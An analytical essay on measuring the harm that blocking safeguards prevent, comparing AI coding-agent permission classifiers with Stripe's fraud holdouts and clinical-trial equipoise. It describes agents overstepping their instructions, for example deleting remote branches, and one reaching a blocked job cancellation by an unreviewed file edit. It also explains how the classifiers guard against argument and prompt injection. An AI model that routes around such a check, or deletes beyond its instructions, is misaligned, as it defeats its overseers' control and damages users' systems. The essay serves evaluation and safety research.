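# Randomized pass-through holdouts for evaluating systems that block actions

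## Why a system that blocks actions cannot see what it prevented

A randomized pass-through holdout measures how much harm a safeguard prevents when it works by stopping actions before they happen. Payment companies use such safeguards against card fraud. More recently, the makers of AI coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a user's machine, have begun to use them against their own agents' mistakes. To run a holdout, the operator lets a small random share of the actions that the safeguard would have stopped go ahead, and observes what happens. The reason for letting them through is that a blocking system's records don't show what the blocked actions would have done.

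Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic built a permission system called auto mode to block commands like this one, which are destructive and may go beyond what the user meant. Here, the vague request may have referred only to the local copies.

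A log of that block would record the command, the verdict and a reason, but not whether the branches contained unfinished work, whether a colleague had another copy, or whether the user wanted them gone. Anthropic knows that agents make this mistake because one deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and the company recorded the case in its internal incident log. Once a safeguard blocks these commands, such cases no longer reach the incident log.

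A flagged action is a proposed action that the blocking system would stop under its normal rule. The system normally stops every flagged action, so nobody observes what any of them would have done, while the actions it allows do run and their effects can be observed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to evaluation data that come from the same decision system one is trying to improve. Collecting more of the same data does not help, because the outcome of every additional blocked action is also missing.

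### How auto mode and Auto-review reach a decision

Most of what Claude Code does in auto mode runs without a model checking it. Read-only tools such as file search are on a fixed allowlist, and users can add narrow rules of their own. Edits to files inside the project folder also go through, because version control lets the user review them later. Everything else (shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes elsewhere on the machine) goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether the action may run.

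The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and removes tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

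After a block, the session continues. The system gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer path rather than try to bypass the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. Auto mode began as an option, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The default classifier has also changed from Sonnet 4.6, the model used for the March figures, to Sonnet 5, so those figures describe an earlier version of the system.

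OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval for actions based on where they take place, not which tool it uses. It works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands, but cannot reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. To do anything outside it, the agent has to ask, and under Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate reviewer agent answers instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer works from a compact transcript that includes tool results, and returns a decision with its rationale. After a denial, the agent may continue only with a "materially safer" alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last fifty reviews, abort the turn. The user can also overrule a denial for one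 retry, which the reviewer then considers afresh.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of this process from OpenAI's internal use, labeled illustrative. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer considered the remaining 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer could have prevented something only in those seven cases, and the snapshot does not include what any of the seven denied actions would have done.

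### What error rates leave out

Filters are usually judged by precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful actions that the filter flags. Anthropic tested its whole pipeline on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than its user authorized, it let 17% through, which puts recall at 83%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, it missed 5.7%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, so adding the classifier's second stage blocks fewer harmless calls but misses more overeager actions.

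With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Recall also varies greatly with the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about branches, cluster jobs, services and stored files, and it let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Many of those were file edits that never reach the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues stress that their test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's.

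Precision is harder to estimate because it depends on how common harmful actions are. If 10 calls in 10,000 are harmful, then at Anthropic's rates the classifier would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless calls, so roughly one block in six would be justified. If 100 are harmful, it would block 83 of them and the same 40 harmless calls, so two blocks in three would be justified.

Exact values for both ratios would still not measure harm. The 52 actions were labelled overeager because an employee denied them or someone flagged them afterwards, which is a judgement about the action, not a record of damage. The ratios also give an action on an unwanted scratch branch the same weight as one on a production database. An analyst can't always tell what damage a blocked command would have done by reading it later. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `make clean`,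 a routine command for removing build files. It does that in one project folder, but in another, where the build file defines "clean" differently, the same command deletes the source code and the repository's history.

### The agent tries something else

Prevented harm needs a definition in terms of outcomes. It is the harm that would have followed if the flagged actions had run, minus the harm that still followed after the system blocked them. For a single flagged action, write Y(run) for all the harm that follows if it runs, and Y(block) for all the harm that follows if the system stops it, including the harm from whatever the agent does next. Then

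prevented harm = the sum, over all flagged actions, of Y(run) − Y(block).

For a blocked action, careful monitoring can supply Y(block) but never Y(run). In lending, Y(block) is nearly zero, since the bank loses no money on a loan it did not make. A blocked agent, however, still has its task and usually another way to attempt it, so more can happen after the block. Four of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot led straight to a different action. In the other three, the user made the final decision, and if a user approves the original action, the block only delays it.

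When a system blocks one route, an agent can reach the same result by another. Ji and colleagues describe a case in which the permission system blocks a command to cancel someone else's cluster job but lets through, without review, an edit that removes the same job from a file in the project folder. They also ran the same model on the same requests with the permission system switched off, so the blocks can be compared with the change in results. Safe success here means the agent did the task without touching anything off limits.

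| Task (32 requests each) | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Safe success without auto mode | Safe success with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 6 | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Clean up stored files | 6 | 1 | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Clean up branches | 5 | 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Restart services | 1 | 13 | 43.8% | 59.4% |

The job cancellation task had fifteen correct blocks and no change in safe success, while the only task that improved had one correct block. With so few requests per task, some of this is surely chance. Safe success is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a block that turned a damaging run into a harmless failure would not change the percentage. The fifteen blocks may still have prevented some harm, but the table suggests that the number of blocks is a very poor guide to what they achieved.

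Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file when the agent runs it. TS-Guard, a guardrail model and one of the safeguards they tested, blocked the harmful command in nine tasks (8.8%), but the file ended up damaged in 96 (94.1%). If all nine blocks had held, at most 93 tasks could have ended in damage, so in at least three the file was damaged despite the block. The same agent with no approval step did damage in 73 tasks, though each system had only one attempt at each task. TS-Guard also blocked 8.8% of a matching set of tasks in which the tool was harmless, and a dashboard would count those blocks the same way as the blocks on harmful commands.

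*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured both how accurately guardrails judged the actions of agents that operate a desktop computer and how a guardrail changed the outcomes of their tasks. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly. When it blocked an action, the agent received a short explanation and could revise its proposal up to twice. Across 45 tasks with a hidden hazard, the agent completed 37.8% unsafely without the guardrail and 33.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. One of those two became a safe success, and the other ended when the retries ran out. A third task, which had gone well without the guardrail, failed with it. The gain was small partly because the guardrails did much worse on actions from these hazardous tasks than on the rest of the test. Nobody could have predicted a gain of two tasks from the 79.9% accuracy.

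Operators can count only residual harm, the harm that still occurs with the safeguard in place. It includes damage from actions the classifier misses, actions it never reviews, and whatever the agent tries after a block. Low residual harm is not evidence of prevention, since a careful agent produces the same result. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, tried to mislead three OpenAI models with malicious error messages in 324 simulated episodes without protection, and none of the models proposed an unauthorized action. Any safeguard added there would have shown no residual harm without preventing any, so Retinraj gives a control no credit for efficacy when the unprotected model proposes no harm. In tests where harm does occur, the amount also depends on the agent. On another benchmark, Wu and colleagues found harm in 19.7% of tasks with one unprotected agent and in 52.7%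 with another.

### What the companies have measured

Experimenters can run the same task with and without a safeguard because nothing real is at stake. The two companies' published evaluations of their live systems do not include that comparison for the actions they block. Anthropic's March figures come from labelled real calls and synthetic attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic posted in August, describes three incidents that the company credits auto mode with preventing. One was an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and delete hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. The harm is plausible, but it is inferred from the commands. The post also compares auto mode with manual approval, but that comparison does not involve letting a random share of blocked actions run.

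For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues measured approval rates on real requests but measured recall mostly on synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, 99.3% of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) and 96.1% of the cases in a hard monitoring benchmark. In production, OpenAI tracks rejections, delays and user overrides, and has people and AI systems attack the reviewer to find weaknesses. Overrides come closest to showing what blocked actions would have done, because some of those actions then run. But users choose which actions to override, presumably those they believe are safe, so the results are a poor guide to the actions that stay blocked.

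None of these posts reports releasing flagged actions, which means letting them proceed because a random draw selected them. A pass-through holdout would release a small share of flagged actions and record the harm that follows each release, much as the payment company Stripe has done with charges that its fraud model would block. Because similar actions are released or blocked only by chance, the average harm after a release minus the average harm after a block estimates how much harm a block prevents on average.

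## How payment-fraud systems let some flagged charges through

When a thief buys something online with a stolen card number, the real cardholder usually notices the charge later and disputes it. The card's bank then takes the money back from the merchant in what is called a chargeback. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, trains a model to score each charge by how likely it is to lead to a chargeback, and blocks charges with high scores. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained how the company came to let some of those charges through. He had outlined the idea in a 2015 talk with the same title. Stripe has rebuilt its models since then, so both talks describe an older system.

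In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 on that year's payments and tested it on charges from October. The results looked good, and Stripe began to block every charge that scored above 50. A year later it trained a new model with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, but this one did much worse in testing and also did badly in production. The main cause was that the first model had been blocking the charges that looked most like fraud. A blocked charge never leads to a dispute, so the second model's training data no longer contained much of the fraud it was supposed to find. Manapat agreed with the common guess that fraudsters adapt, but not that they adapt enough to explain such a large drop.

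Leela Senthil Nathan warned in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another Stripe talk from 2018, that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked. Legitimate customers can also be harmed, as Andrew Blevins described in *Beware of False Positive Accumulation* (2018), which recalls his work on a fraud model at IMVU, an online social platform. His team learned from chargebacks which frauds the model had missed and could build another model to catch them. But the team couldn't see which good customers the existing models were turning away, and each new model turned away more.

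### Releasing 5% of flagged charges

Stripe needed to estimate what its payments would have looked like without blocking. In its first design, charges that scored below 50 went through as before, and each charge above 50 had a 5% chance of being let through, whatever its score. Manapat illustrated the calculation with invented figures for a million charges.

| Score | Charges | Outcomes observed | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Estimated frauds in the group |
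|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released charges, 4,000 were fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. The release probability is one in twenty, so each released charge represents 20 flagged ones, and the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000 among all flagged charges. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which brings the total to about 90,000. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 divided by 90,000, or about 0.89.

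Without the releases, Stripe would have known only that it had blocked 100,000 charges and missed 10,000 frauds. The blocked charges could have been all fraudulent or all legitimate, so recall could have been anything from zero to 0.91. The recall of 0.89 is what the blocking rule would achieve with no holdout. During the holdout, the system stops only about 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 84%, because it deliberately lets 4,000 through. Merchants also gain 1,000 legitimate sales.

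The released charges can also be used to estimate the effect of changing the blocking threshold. Manapat imagined a merchant complaining that Stripe was blocking known good customers, and someone proposing to raise the threshold from 50 to 70. The released charges with scores in that range show roughly how much fraud the change would let in and how many sales it would recover. Engineers can also test any number of new models on the released charges, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running. When they train a new model, they count each released charge 20 times so that fraud makes up about the same share of the data as it would without blocking.

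The harm prevented by blocking fraudulent payments is mostly financial. An analyst can estimate it by adding up the losses from the fraudulent charges that were let through and multiplying by 20. This assumes that no loss follows a block, which is only roughly true because a thief who fails with one card may succeed with another.

### Spending a fraud budget where the model is unsure

Releasing 5% of flagged charges regardless of score spends money on charges whose outcome is nearly certain. If the model is accurate, a charge that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore switched to a release probability that falls as the score rises. In Manapat's examples, a charge with a score of 55 has a 30% chance of release and one with a score of 65 has a 20% chance. At a score of 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in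 10,000. He said the real curve was much flatter than the one in his chart.

For each charge, the system looks up the release probability for the charge's score and draws a random number. If the number is lower than the probability, the charge goes through. The system records the score, the release probability, what it would normally have done and what it did. Analysts later weight each released charge by one divided by its recorded release probability.

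Manapat suggested thinking of the cost as a budget. A company's risk team might let the engineers "spend $10,000 a month incurring fraud intentionally". To see the benefit of a falling curve, suppose the million charges in the table are a month's traffic and each fraud costs $50, so the budget covers 200 released frauds a month. Suppose also that 40,000 of the flagged charges have scores near the threshold and half of them are fraudulent, while the other 60,000 have high scores and are all fraudulent.

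With a uniform release probability, Stripe could release only 0.25% of flagged charges and stay within the budget. That would let through about 100 charges near the threshold, 50 of them fraudulent, and 150 high-scoring frauds. Three-quarters of the money would be spent confirming that high-scoring charges are fraudulent. If Stripe instead released one in 2,000 of the high-scoring charges, they would account for only 30 of the 200 frauds the budget allows. It could then release 0.85% of the charges near the threshold, or 340 charges, more than three times as many for the same money.

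The release probability for high scores must stay above zero, or Stripe would learn nothing about good customers whom the model scores as near-certain fraudsters. Very low probabilities also make the estimates unstable, because a single released charge may represent thousands of others. Releasing more charges would narrow the margin of error but let more fraud through.

### Waiting for disputes and releasing whole sessions

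It takes time to learn whether a released charge was fraudulent. A cardholder may notice a fraudulent charge after a week or after two months, so Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to come in. The model it trained at the end of December therefore used no payments from after October. A holdout has the same delay. If fraudsters change their methods in March, the released charges won't fully show the change until May. An analyst who counts too early will record some frauds as legitimate sales and overestimate how many legitimate customers the model blocks.

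Manapat also warned that the method assumes events are independent, but individual charges are not. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, the fraudster would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one charge through just by retrying. The results would also be hard to interpret, because some attempts happen only after an earlier one has failed.

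His solution was to make one random draw per checkout session to decide whether to allow or block every attempt in it. The allowed sessions then show what customers and thieves do when they aren't blocked. But sessions are not always independent, because the same criminal group may run hundreds of them with different cards.

### What Stripe has disclosed since

Stripe still appears to do something similar. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the current documentation for its fraud product Radar, Stripe changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments". It does this to measure its models' performance, including recall and false positive rate (the share of legitimate payments they block), and to collect data for new models. If Stripe lowers the score of a risky charge, a merchant that blocks on the score will accept a charge it would otherwise have refused. Stripe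 doesn't disclose whether it raises scores, lowers them, or both, how many it changes, or whether it chooses them at random, so the resemblance to Manapat's design is an inference. The practice may also be changing. According to *Risk setting and risk controls*, Stripe is retiring the default rule that blocks on this score and moving merchants to controls that use separate models.

Stripe's published error rates also imply that it has some way of estimating how blocked charges would have turned out, since nobody can count wrongly blocked legitimate payments directly from the records. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) puts the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%, and its *Optimizing payments at scale* (2026) puts it at less than 0.05%. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a newsletter article based on Stripe's public engineering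 posts, mentions "proprietary techniques" for making such estimates but doesn't describe them.

### Why payments suit the method

The loss from a released charge is limited, consisting mainly of the amount charged, a dispute fee and the merchant's time. The company knows roughly how large this loss could be before making the draw, so it can set a monthly budget. However, card networks also monitor each merchant's chargeback rate, and a merchant whose rate stays too high can face fines or restrictions on taking cards, according to Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*. Blevins called the penalty at IMVU "catastrophic". For a merchant already close to the limit, a few released frauds could cost far more than the charges themselves, so a careful design would leave such merchants out.

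Most of the harm to the cardholder is reversible. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* (2025), an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, Patrick McKenzie describes how a customer in the United States can dispute a charge and get the money back if the merchant accepts the dispute or loses it. The cardholder still has to notice and report the charge, and perhaps replace the card.

Cardholders also supply the outcome data, because they have their own reasons to report fraud and an established way to do it. But Stripe notes that some banks settle fraud internally and never report it to the card network, so a fraudulent charge that was let through can look legitimate. Senthil Nathan pointed out that merchants and banks may also disagree about what counts as fraud. Stripe sometimes refunds a suspicious charge before the cardholder disputes it. This limits the loss but also prevents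 the dispute, so an analyst has to decide how to count those refunds.

Finally, payment companies have a very large number of charges to sample from. They need that many because fraud is much rarer than in Manapat's example. Stripe estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At that rate, a million charges would contain about 1,000 frauds. If the model caught 800 of them and wrongly blocked 500 legitimate charges, a 5% holdout would release 65 charges, 40 of them fraudulent. A small merchant could take years to collect that many. Stripe processed $1.4 trillion in payments in 2024, according to Sands, and can combine releases from millions of businesses.

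### Who pays for a released fraud

The processor decides which flagged charges to release, but the merchant usually pays for those that turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat described the business as left "holding the bag" after a chargeback. Stripe tells merchants that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, and its terms, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service*, make them liable for all disputes, refunds, reversals and fines. The main exception is a charge that the customer has confirmed through 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card's bank, because liability for fraud then usually passes to that bank.

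Manapat didn't explain whether Stripe reimbursed merchants for the frauds it released, though his $10,000 budget sounds like money the processor sets aside. Stripe's current documentation does not mention compensation where it describes the changed scores. Merchants can ask to opt out of Radar, but the documentation lists no way to refuse only the score changes. Reimbursement would be easy to administer, because the processor's log identifies every charge that only the random draw let through.

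The same release also costs some merchants far more than others. A shop that ships a television loses the television and the postage as well as the payment, while a software company loses little by giving a thief a month's access. In ByteByteGo's example, a food delivery business earns $2 an order, and one fraud can wipe out the profit from nearly 19 good orders. Merchants keep the good sales among the released charges and benefit from better models later. But all of Stripe's customers share those benefits, while each loss falls on the merchant that happened to receive the charge.

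Others in the industry have doubted that companies should or can run such holdouts. In *Virtual Control Group* (2022), Moshe Tocker of Meta objected that control groups are expensive because they let bad activity into the system, that product or regulatory constraints rule them out in many cases, and that chargebacks arrive too slowly. He proposed estimating the fraud among blocked users statistically, from similar users whom the system had allowed. Blevins considered a small random bypass the obvious solution but found it hard to persuade the person in charge of fraud prevention "that sometimes we need to let people defraud us".

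A company can choose how much to spend on a holdout and put most of that money where the model's predictions are least certain, which weakens Tocker's point about cost. The legal objection is harder to answer. European rules, for example, require strong customer authentication for many online payments, which usually means a second proof of identity. A processor can't waive that requirement at random to measure what it prevents.

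### What agent actions lack

An $80 charge can't cost much more than $80 plus fees, but the damage from a coding agent's command, such as `make clean`, depends on where it runs. The company running the agent can therefore limit how many flagged actions it lets through, but a dollar budget would rest on a guess about how much damage each one could do.

Agent actions also have no equivalent of the chargeback, which refunds a cardholder for a fraudulent payment. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch, no bank restores it, and the colleague never agreed to take part in the holdout. Edits inside the project folder are easy to undo, but Claude Code's classifier never checks them. The actions it does check are less likely to be easy to undo.

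Outcomes would also be harder to collect, because developers don't get a list of what an agent changed on a shared server the way cardholders get a statement of every charge. Damage might surface months later or not at all, and the developer might never connect it with the agent. The operator of a holdout would have to inspect the affected systems after each action it lets through.

Volume may be less of an obstacle, although blocks are rare. If 7 in 10,000 actions are denied, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and each denied action has a 5% chance of release, producing the 5,000 releases in Manapat's example would take about 143 million actions. A widely used agent could reach that number, but a single company testing its own internal agents probably could not.

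Agents, like card thieves, often try again after a block, so Manapat's reasoning suggests releasing or blocking everything in a session together. In payments, that exposes a merchant to a few attempted charges at one checkout. But an agent session can include hundreds of commands, and releasing all of them would switch the safeguard off until the task ended.

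## When it is ethical to withhold a safeguard in order to measure it

An operator that runs a pass-through holdout takes commands it would otherwise block as probably harmful and lets a random few of them run on its customers' systems. If one of those commands is harmful, the operator has knowingly exposed someone to harm in order to collect data. Doctors who run clinical trials face a similar problem, because random assignment may give a patient the treatment that the doctor thinks is worse. Their main answer is equipoise, which means real uncertainty among informed people about which of two treatments is better.

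### Whose uncertainty counts

The legal scholar Charles Fried first stated the idea in the 1970s, arguing that a doctor may let chance decide a patient's treatment only if the doctor is personally indifferent between the options. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that this standard puts "nearly insuperable obstacles" in the way of starting or finishing a trial. Few doctors have no preference at all, and those who began with none would probably form one as the first results came in.

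Freedman still held that a doctor who discovers that one treatment is superior must offer it. But under what he called clinical equipoise, a trial may begin when expert practitioners honestly disagree about the preferred treatment, even if the doctor running it leans one way. Nobody who enters such a trial is knowingly disadvantaged. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* adds a condition from Nicolas Fillion, that the trial must be capable of reducing the uncertainty. A company that could release only a handful of flagged actions a year would not meet this condition, because it would take the risk and learn almost nothing.

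Freedman wrote about doctors, who owe a special duty to their patients. A software company doesn't have that kind of relationship with its customers, let alone with their colleagues. In *For the Common Good* (2021), the philosopher Alex John London argues that researchers owe equal concern to everyone whose interests a study puts at risk, whether or not they are patients, which makes his argument easier to apply to software. In his view, researchers may not knowingly sacrifice a participant's basic interests, roughly their health and their freedom to pursue a life they choose, for knowledge that will benefit other people. In practice, London would allow randomization only among options that at least a reasonable minority of informed experts would choose for that person.

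Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?*, interviewed 15 clinical researchers, 15 chairs of research ethics boards and 15 philosophers, and found that the interviewees defined equipoise in several ways. A company that claims equipoise for a holdout should therefore say who disagrees and about what.

### Which flagged actions could pass

An operator that blocks an action is like Freedman's doctor who prefers one treatment. The operator's belief that the action is harmful does not rule out releasing it if other informed people would let it run. Their decision would depend on more than the chance of harm.

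Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful, that a harmful one causes a loss L, and that blocking a harmless one costs c in delay and lost work. If a block prevents the whole loss, blocking is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)c. The two choices break even at

p* = c / (L + c).

If a mistaken block costs a developer $5 of time and a harmful command costs $500 to repair, the break-even probability of harm, p*, is about 1%. An action with a 20% chance of being harmful will probably do no damage, but blocking it is clearly the better choice, because releasing such actions would cost $100 each on average and blocking them would cost $4. If the possible loss is $50,000, p* falls to about one in 10,000. Equipoise requires uncertainty about which choice is better, so an operator can't establish it by pointing out that many flagged actions turn out to be harmless.

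This kind of uncertainty is plausible near a well-chosen threshold. An operator that sets its threshold at the break-even point is nearly indifferent between blocking and allowing the actions just above it, and informed people could easily disagree about how much harm each choice would do. The uncertainty is not plausible at the highest scores, where actions are almost certainly harmful. Blocking them loses almost no benefit, so hardly anyone would recommend letting them run.

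Agents complicate this slightly because damage may follow even after a block, as it did in some of the tests by Wu and colleagues. An expert might therefore doubt that blocking a dangerous command achieves much, but even a useless block is no worse than letting the command run. There would be a reason to prefer letting it run only if evidence showed that blocking leads to something worse.

Auto mode's classifier returns a verdict without a published score, so an outsider can't tell which of its blocks are close calls. An operator could find them by showing a sample of flagged actions, without the verdicts, to several engineers who did not build the safeguard. An action would be eligible for the holdout only if, say, at least a third of the engineers would let it run. This is a rough version of London's test, and it also guards against treating the company's own staff as the whole expert community.

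Some disagreements of this kind can be resolved by looking more closely. The engineers might disagree about `make clean`, but anyone can settle the question by reading the project's build file. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 allows experiments on people only for results that researchers can't get by other means. On that principle, an operator should read the file before considering a random release.

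In the fraud-budget example, a holdout that released only close calls, meaning charges near the threshold, would leave out three-quarters of the fraud that blocking prevents. Stripe occasionally releases even a charge that scored 100. Equipoise can't justify this, because everyone involved expects that charge to be fraudulent. The justification has to be the size and type of the loss, which is a sum of money that someone can repay and not a basic interest in London's sense.

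### The case for letting some actions through

The strongest argument for holdouts comes from safeguards that did harm while appearing to work. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (Echt et al., 1991). Doctors who refused on principle to withhold the drugs would have continued a treatment that raised their patients' risk of death. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* says Freedman's view prevailed partly because of this general pattern, in which trials found that treatments clinicians strongly believed in were ineffective.

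A count of blocked commands, like a count of suppressed heartbeats, measures an intervention's direct effect rather than the harm it is meant to prevent. Blocking can also cause harm. It stops legitimate work, often without the operator noticing, as Blevins found at IMVU. The agent that Wu and colleagues tested damaged files in more tasks with the TS-Guard guardrail than with no approval step. That difference may be due to chance, but operators can't assume that adding a safeguard like this is the cautious choice.

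A company that imposes an untested safeguard on everyone is also trying something out on people who never agreed to it, and it won't learn the result. People still tend to object to the experiment and not to the untested policy. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert catheters could print the precautions on every doctor's badge or display them on a wall poster. Participants mostly accepted either policy for all patients, but many more objected when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives.

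Meyer's result answers some critics of holdouts, but only when both options are acceptable on their own. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people did not dislike a company's experiment more than they disliked its worst condition. In a holdout, the worst condition is letting a flagged action run. Developers who turn off their agents' permission checks accept that condition for themselves, so objections to running a holdout among them may be mostly objections to randomization. Someone who would never let an agent delete shared branches unchecked objects to the condition itself, and Meyer's result gives no reason to discount that objection.

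### The people who never agreed

*Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* treats equipoise as necessary but not sufficient for an ethical trial. Equipoise gives a committee grounds to approve the trial, but the doctor still has a duty to each patient and must use clinical judgement in each case. The corresponding rule for a holdout would be to exclude any action the operator has specific reason to think dangerous, even if it is uncertain whether actions of that type should be blocked.

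Consent is harder to get for a holdout than for a drug trial, where the person who agrees is usually also the person at risk. A developer who accepts a coding agent's terms might agree to a holdout, but the risk also falls on the colleague who owns the branch and the customers who depend on the service that the agent restarts. Payment holdouts have the same problem, since the merchant has a contract with the processor and the cardholder often has none. An employer could enroll a whole repository and tell everyone who works on it. This would address the colleague's consent better than terms of service do, though an employee may not feel free to refuse.

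Medical researchers face a similar difficulty in cluster trials, which assign whole wards or villages to a treatment at random, so individuals can't easily avoid it. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of guidelines for these trials, lets an ethics committee waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and its interventions pose no more than minimal risk. A holdout might meet that standard if it were limited to small, easily repaired mistakes, but it would not if it included commands on production systems.

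*Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* connects equipoise to waiving or delaying consent, particularly where both treatments are already in common use. If half of all teams would let a certain command run and half would stop it, choosing at random whether to block it exposes a colleague to little they wouldn't face in ordinary work. This argument weakens as more teams agree that the command should be blocked.

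The operator also has an interest in the result. It keeps the data, uses them to improve a product, and may save money by learning that it can relax an expensive safeguard, while the people harmed by the released actions bear the losses. The operator imposes this risk on people who never agreed to it, even though random selection spreads the risk without favouritism and some of those exposed benefit, such as merchants whose released charges turn out to be legitimate. The holdout is much easier to justify if the operator pays for the damage, asks permission from the people it can identify, and lets someone without a stake in the result decide whether to proceed.

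### Meta's seven days and TikTok's year

Two social media companies have withheld protections from some users in order to measure them, with very different limits. Meta says in a short public statement that when it finds content that breaks its rules, it delays enforcement on a small subset and compares the results with cases where it acted immediately. It removes or restricts the held-out content within seven days, and it never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. Meta says it does this to learn how well enforcement reduces the spread of harmful content, so that it can focus its effort where it does the most good.

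A seven-day delay matters because a post can reach most of its audience on the first day, and removing it later does not undo what people saw. Meta doesn't disclose how many posts it holds out or whether it tells anyone affected, such as the target of a hateful post. Removing a post after seven days limits the harm only because a post does its harm gradually. A command that deletes a branch does all its damage at once, so an operator could not limit the damage by stepping in a few days later.

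Bloomberg Businessweek revealed TikTok's test in August 2026. In 2021, the company changed its recommendation algorithm to break up long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting, which could harm someone who sees many of them. It withheld the change from about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, to serve as a control group. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the test lasted up to a year. Businessweek's account relies on a confidential 14-page review that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and that remains under court seal.

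The control group included a 16-year-old from New York, who entered it in January 2022 and died by suicide the following month. According to TikTok's own review, as Carville (2026) reported in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". The reviewers found that 73% of the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or personal struggle but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% did break them.

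Nobody can tell from one case whether the protection would have saved him. Users who had it may also have seen many such videos, and only a comparison of the two groups could show how much difference it made. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, asked TikTok for those results in a letter. The ethical objection is that TikTok had built a protection against a danger it recognized, then withheld it from children without telling them or their parents. That objection doesn't depend on proving that the test caused his death.

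TikTok's purpose makes the test harder to defend. The internal review called the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. By this account, TikTok wanted to know how much the protection would reduce engagement. The senators accepted that "testing for effectiveness is common practice" but were angry that TikTok had tried to weigh safety against engagement. Their distinction is sound, but a company that withholds a safeguard to measure prevented harm will usually get engagement figures from the same control group, and it may be tempted to act on them.

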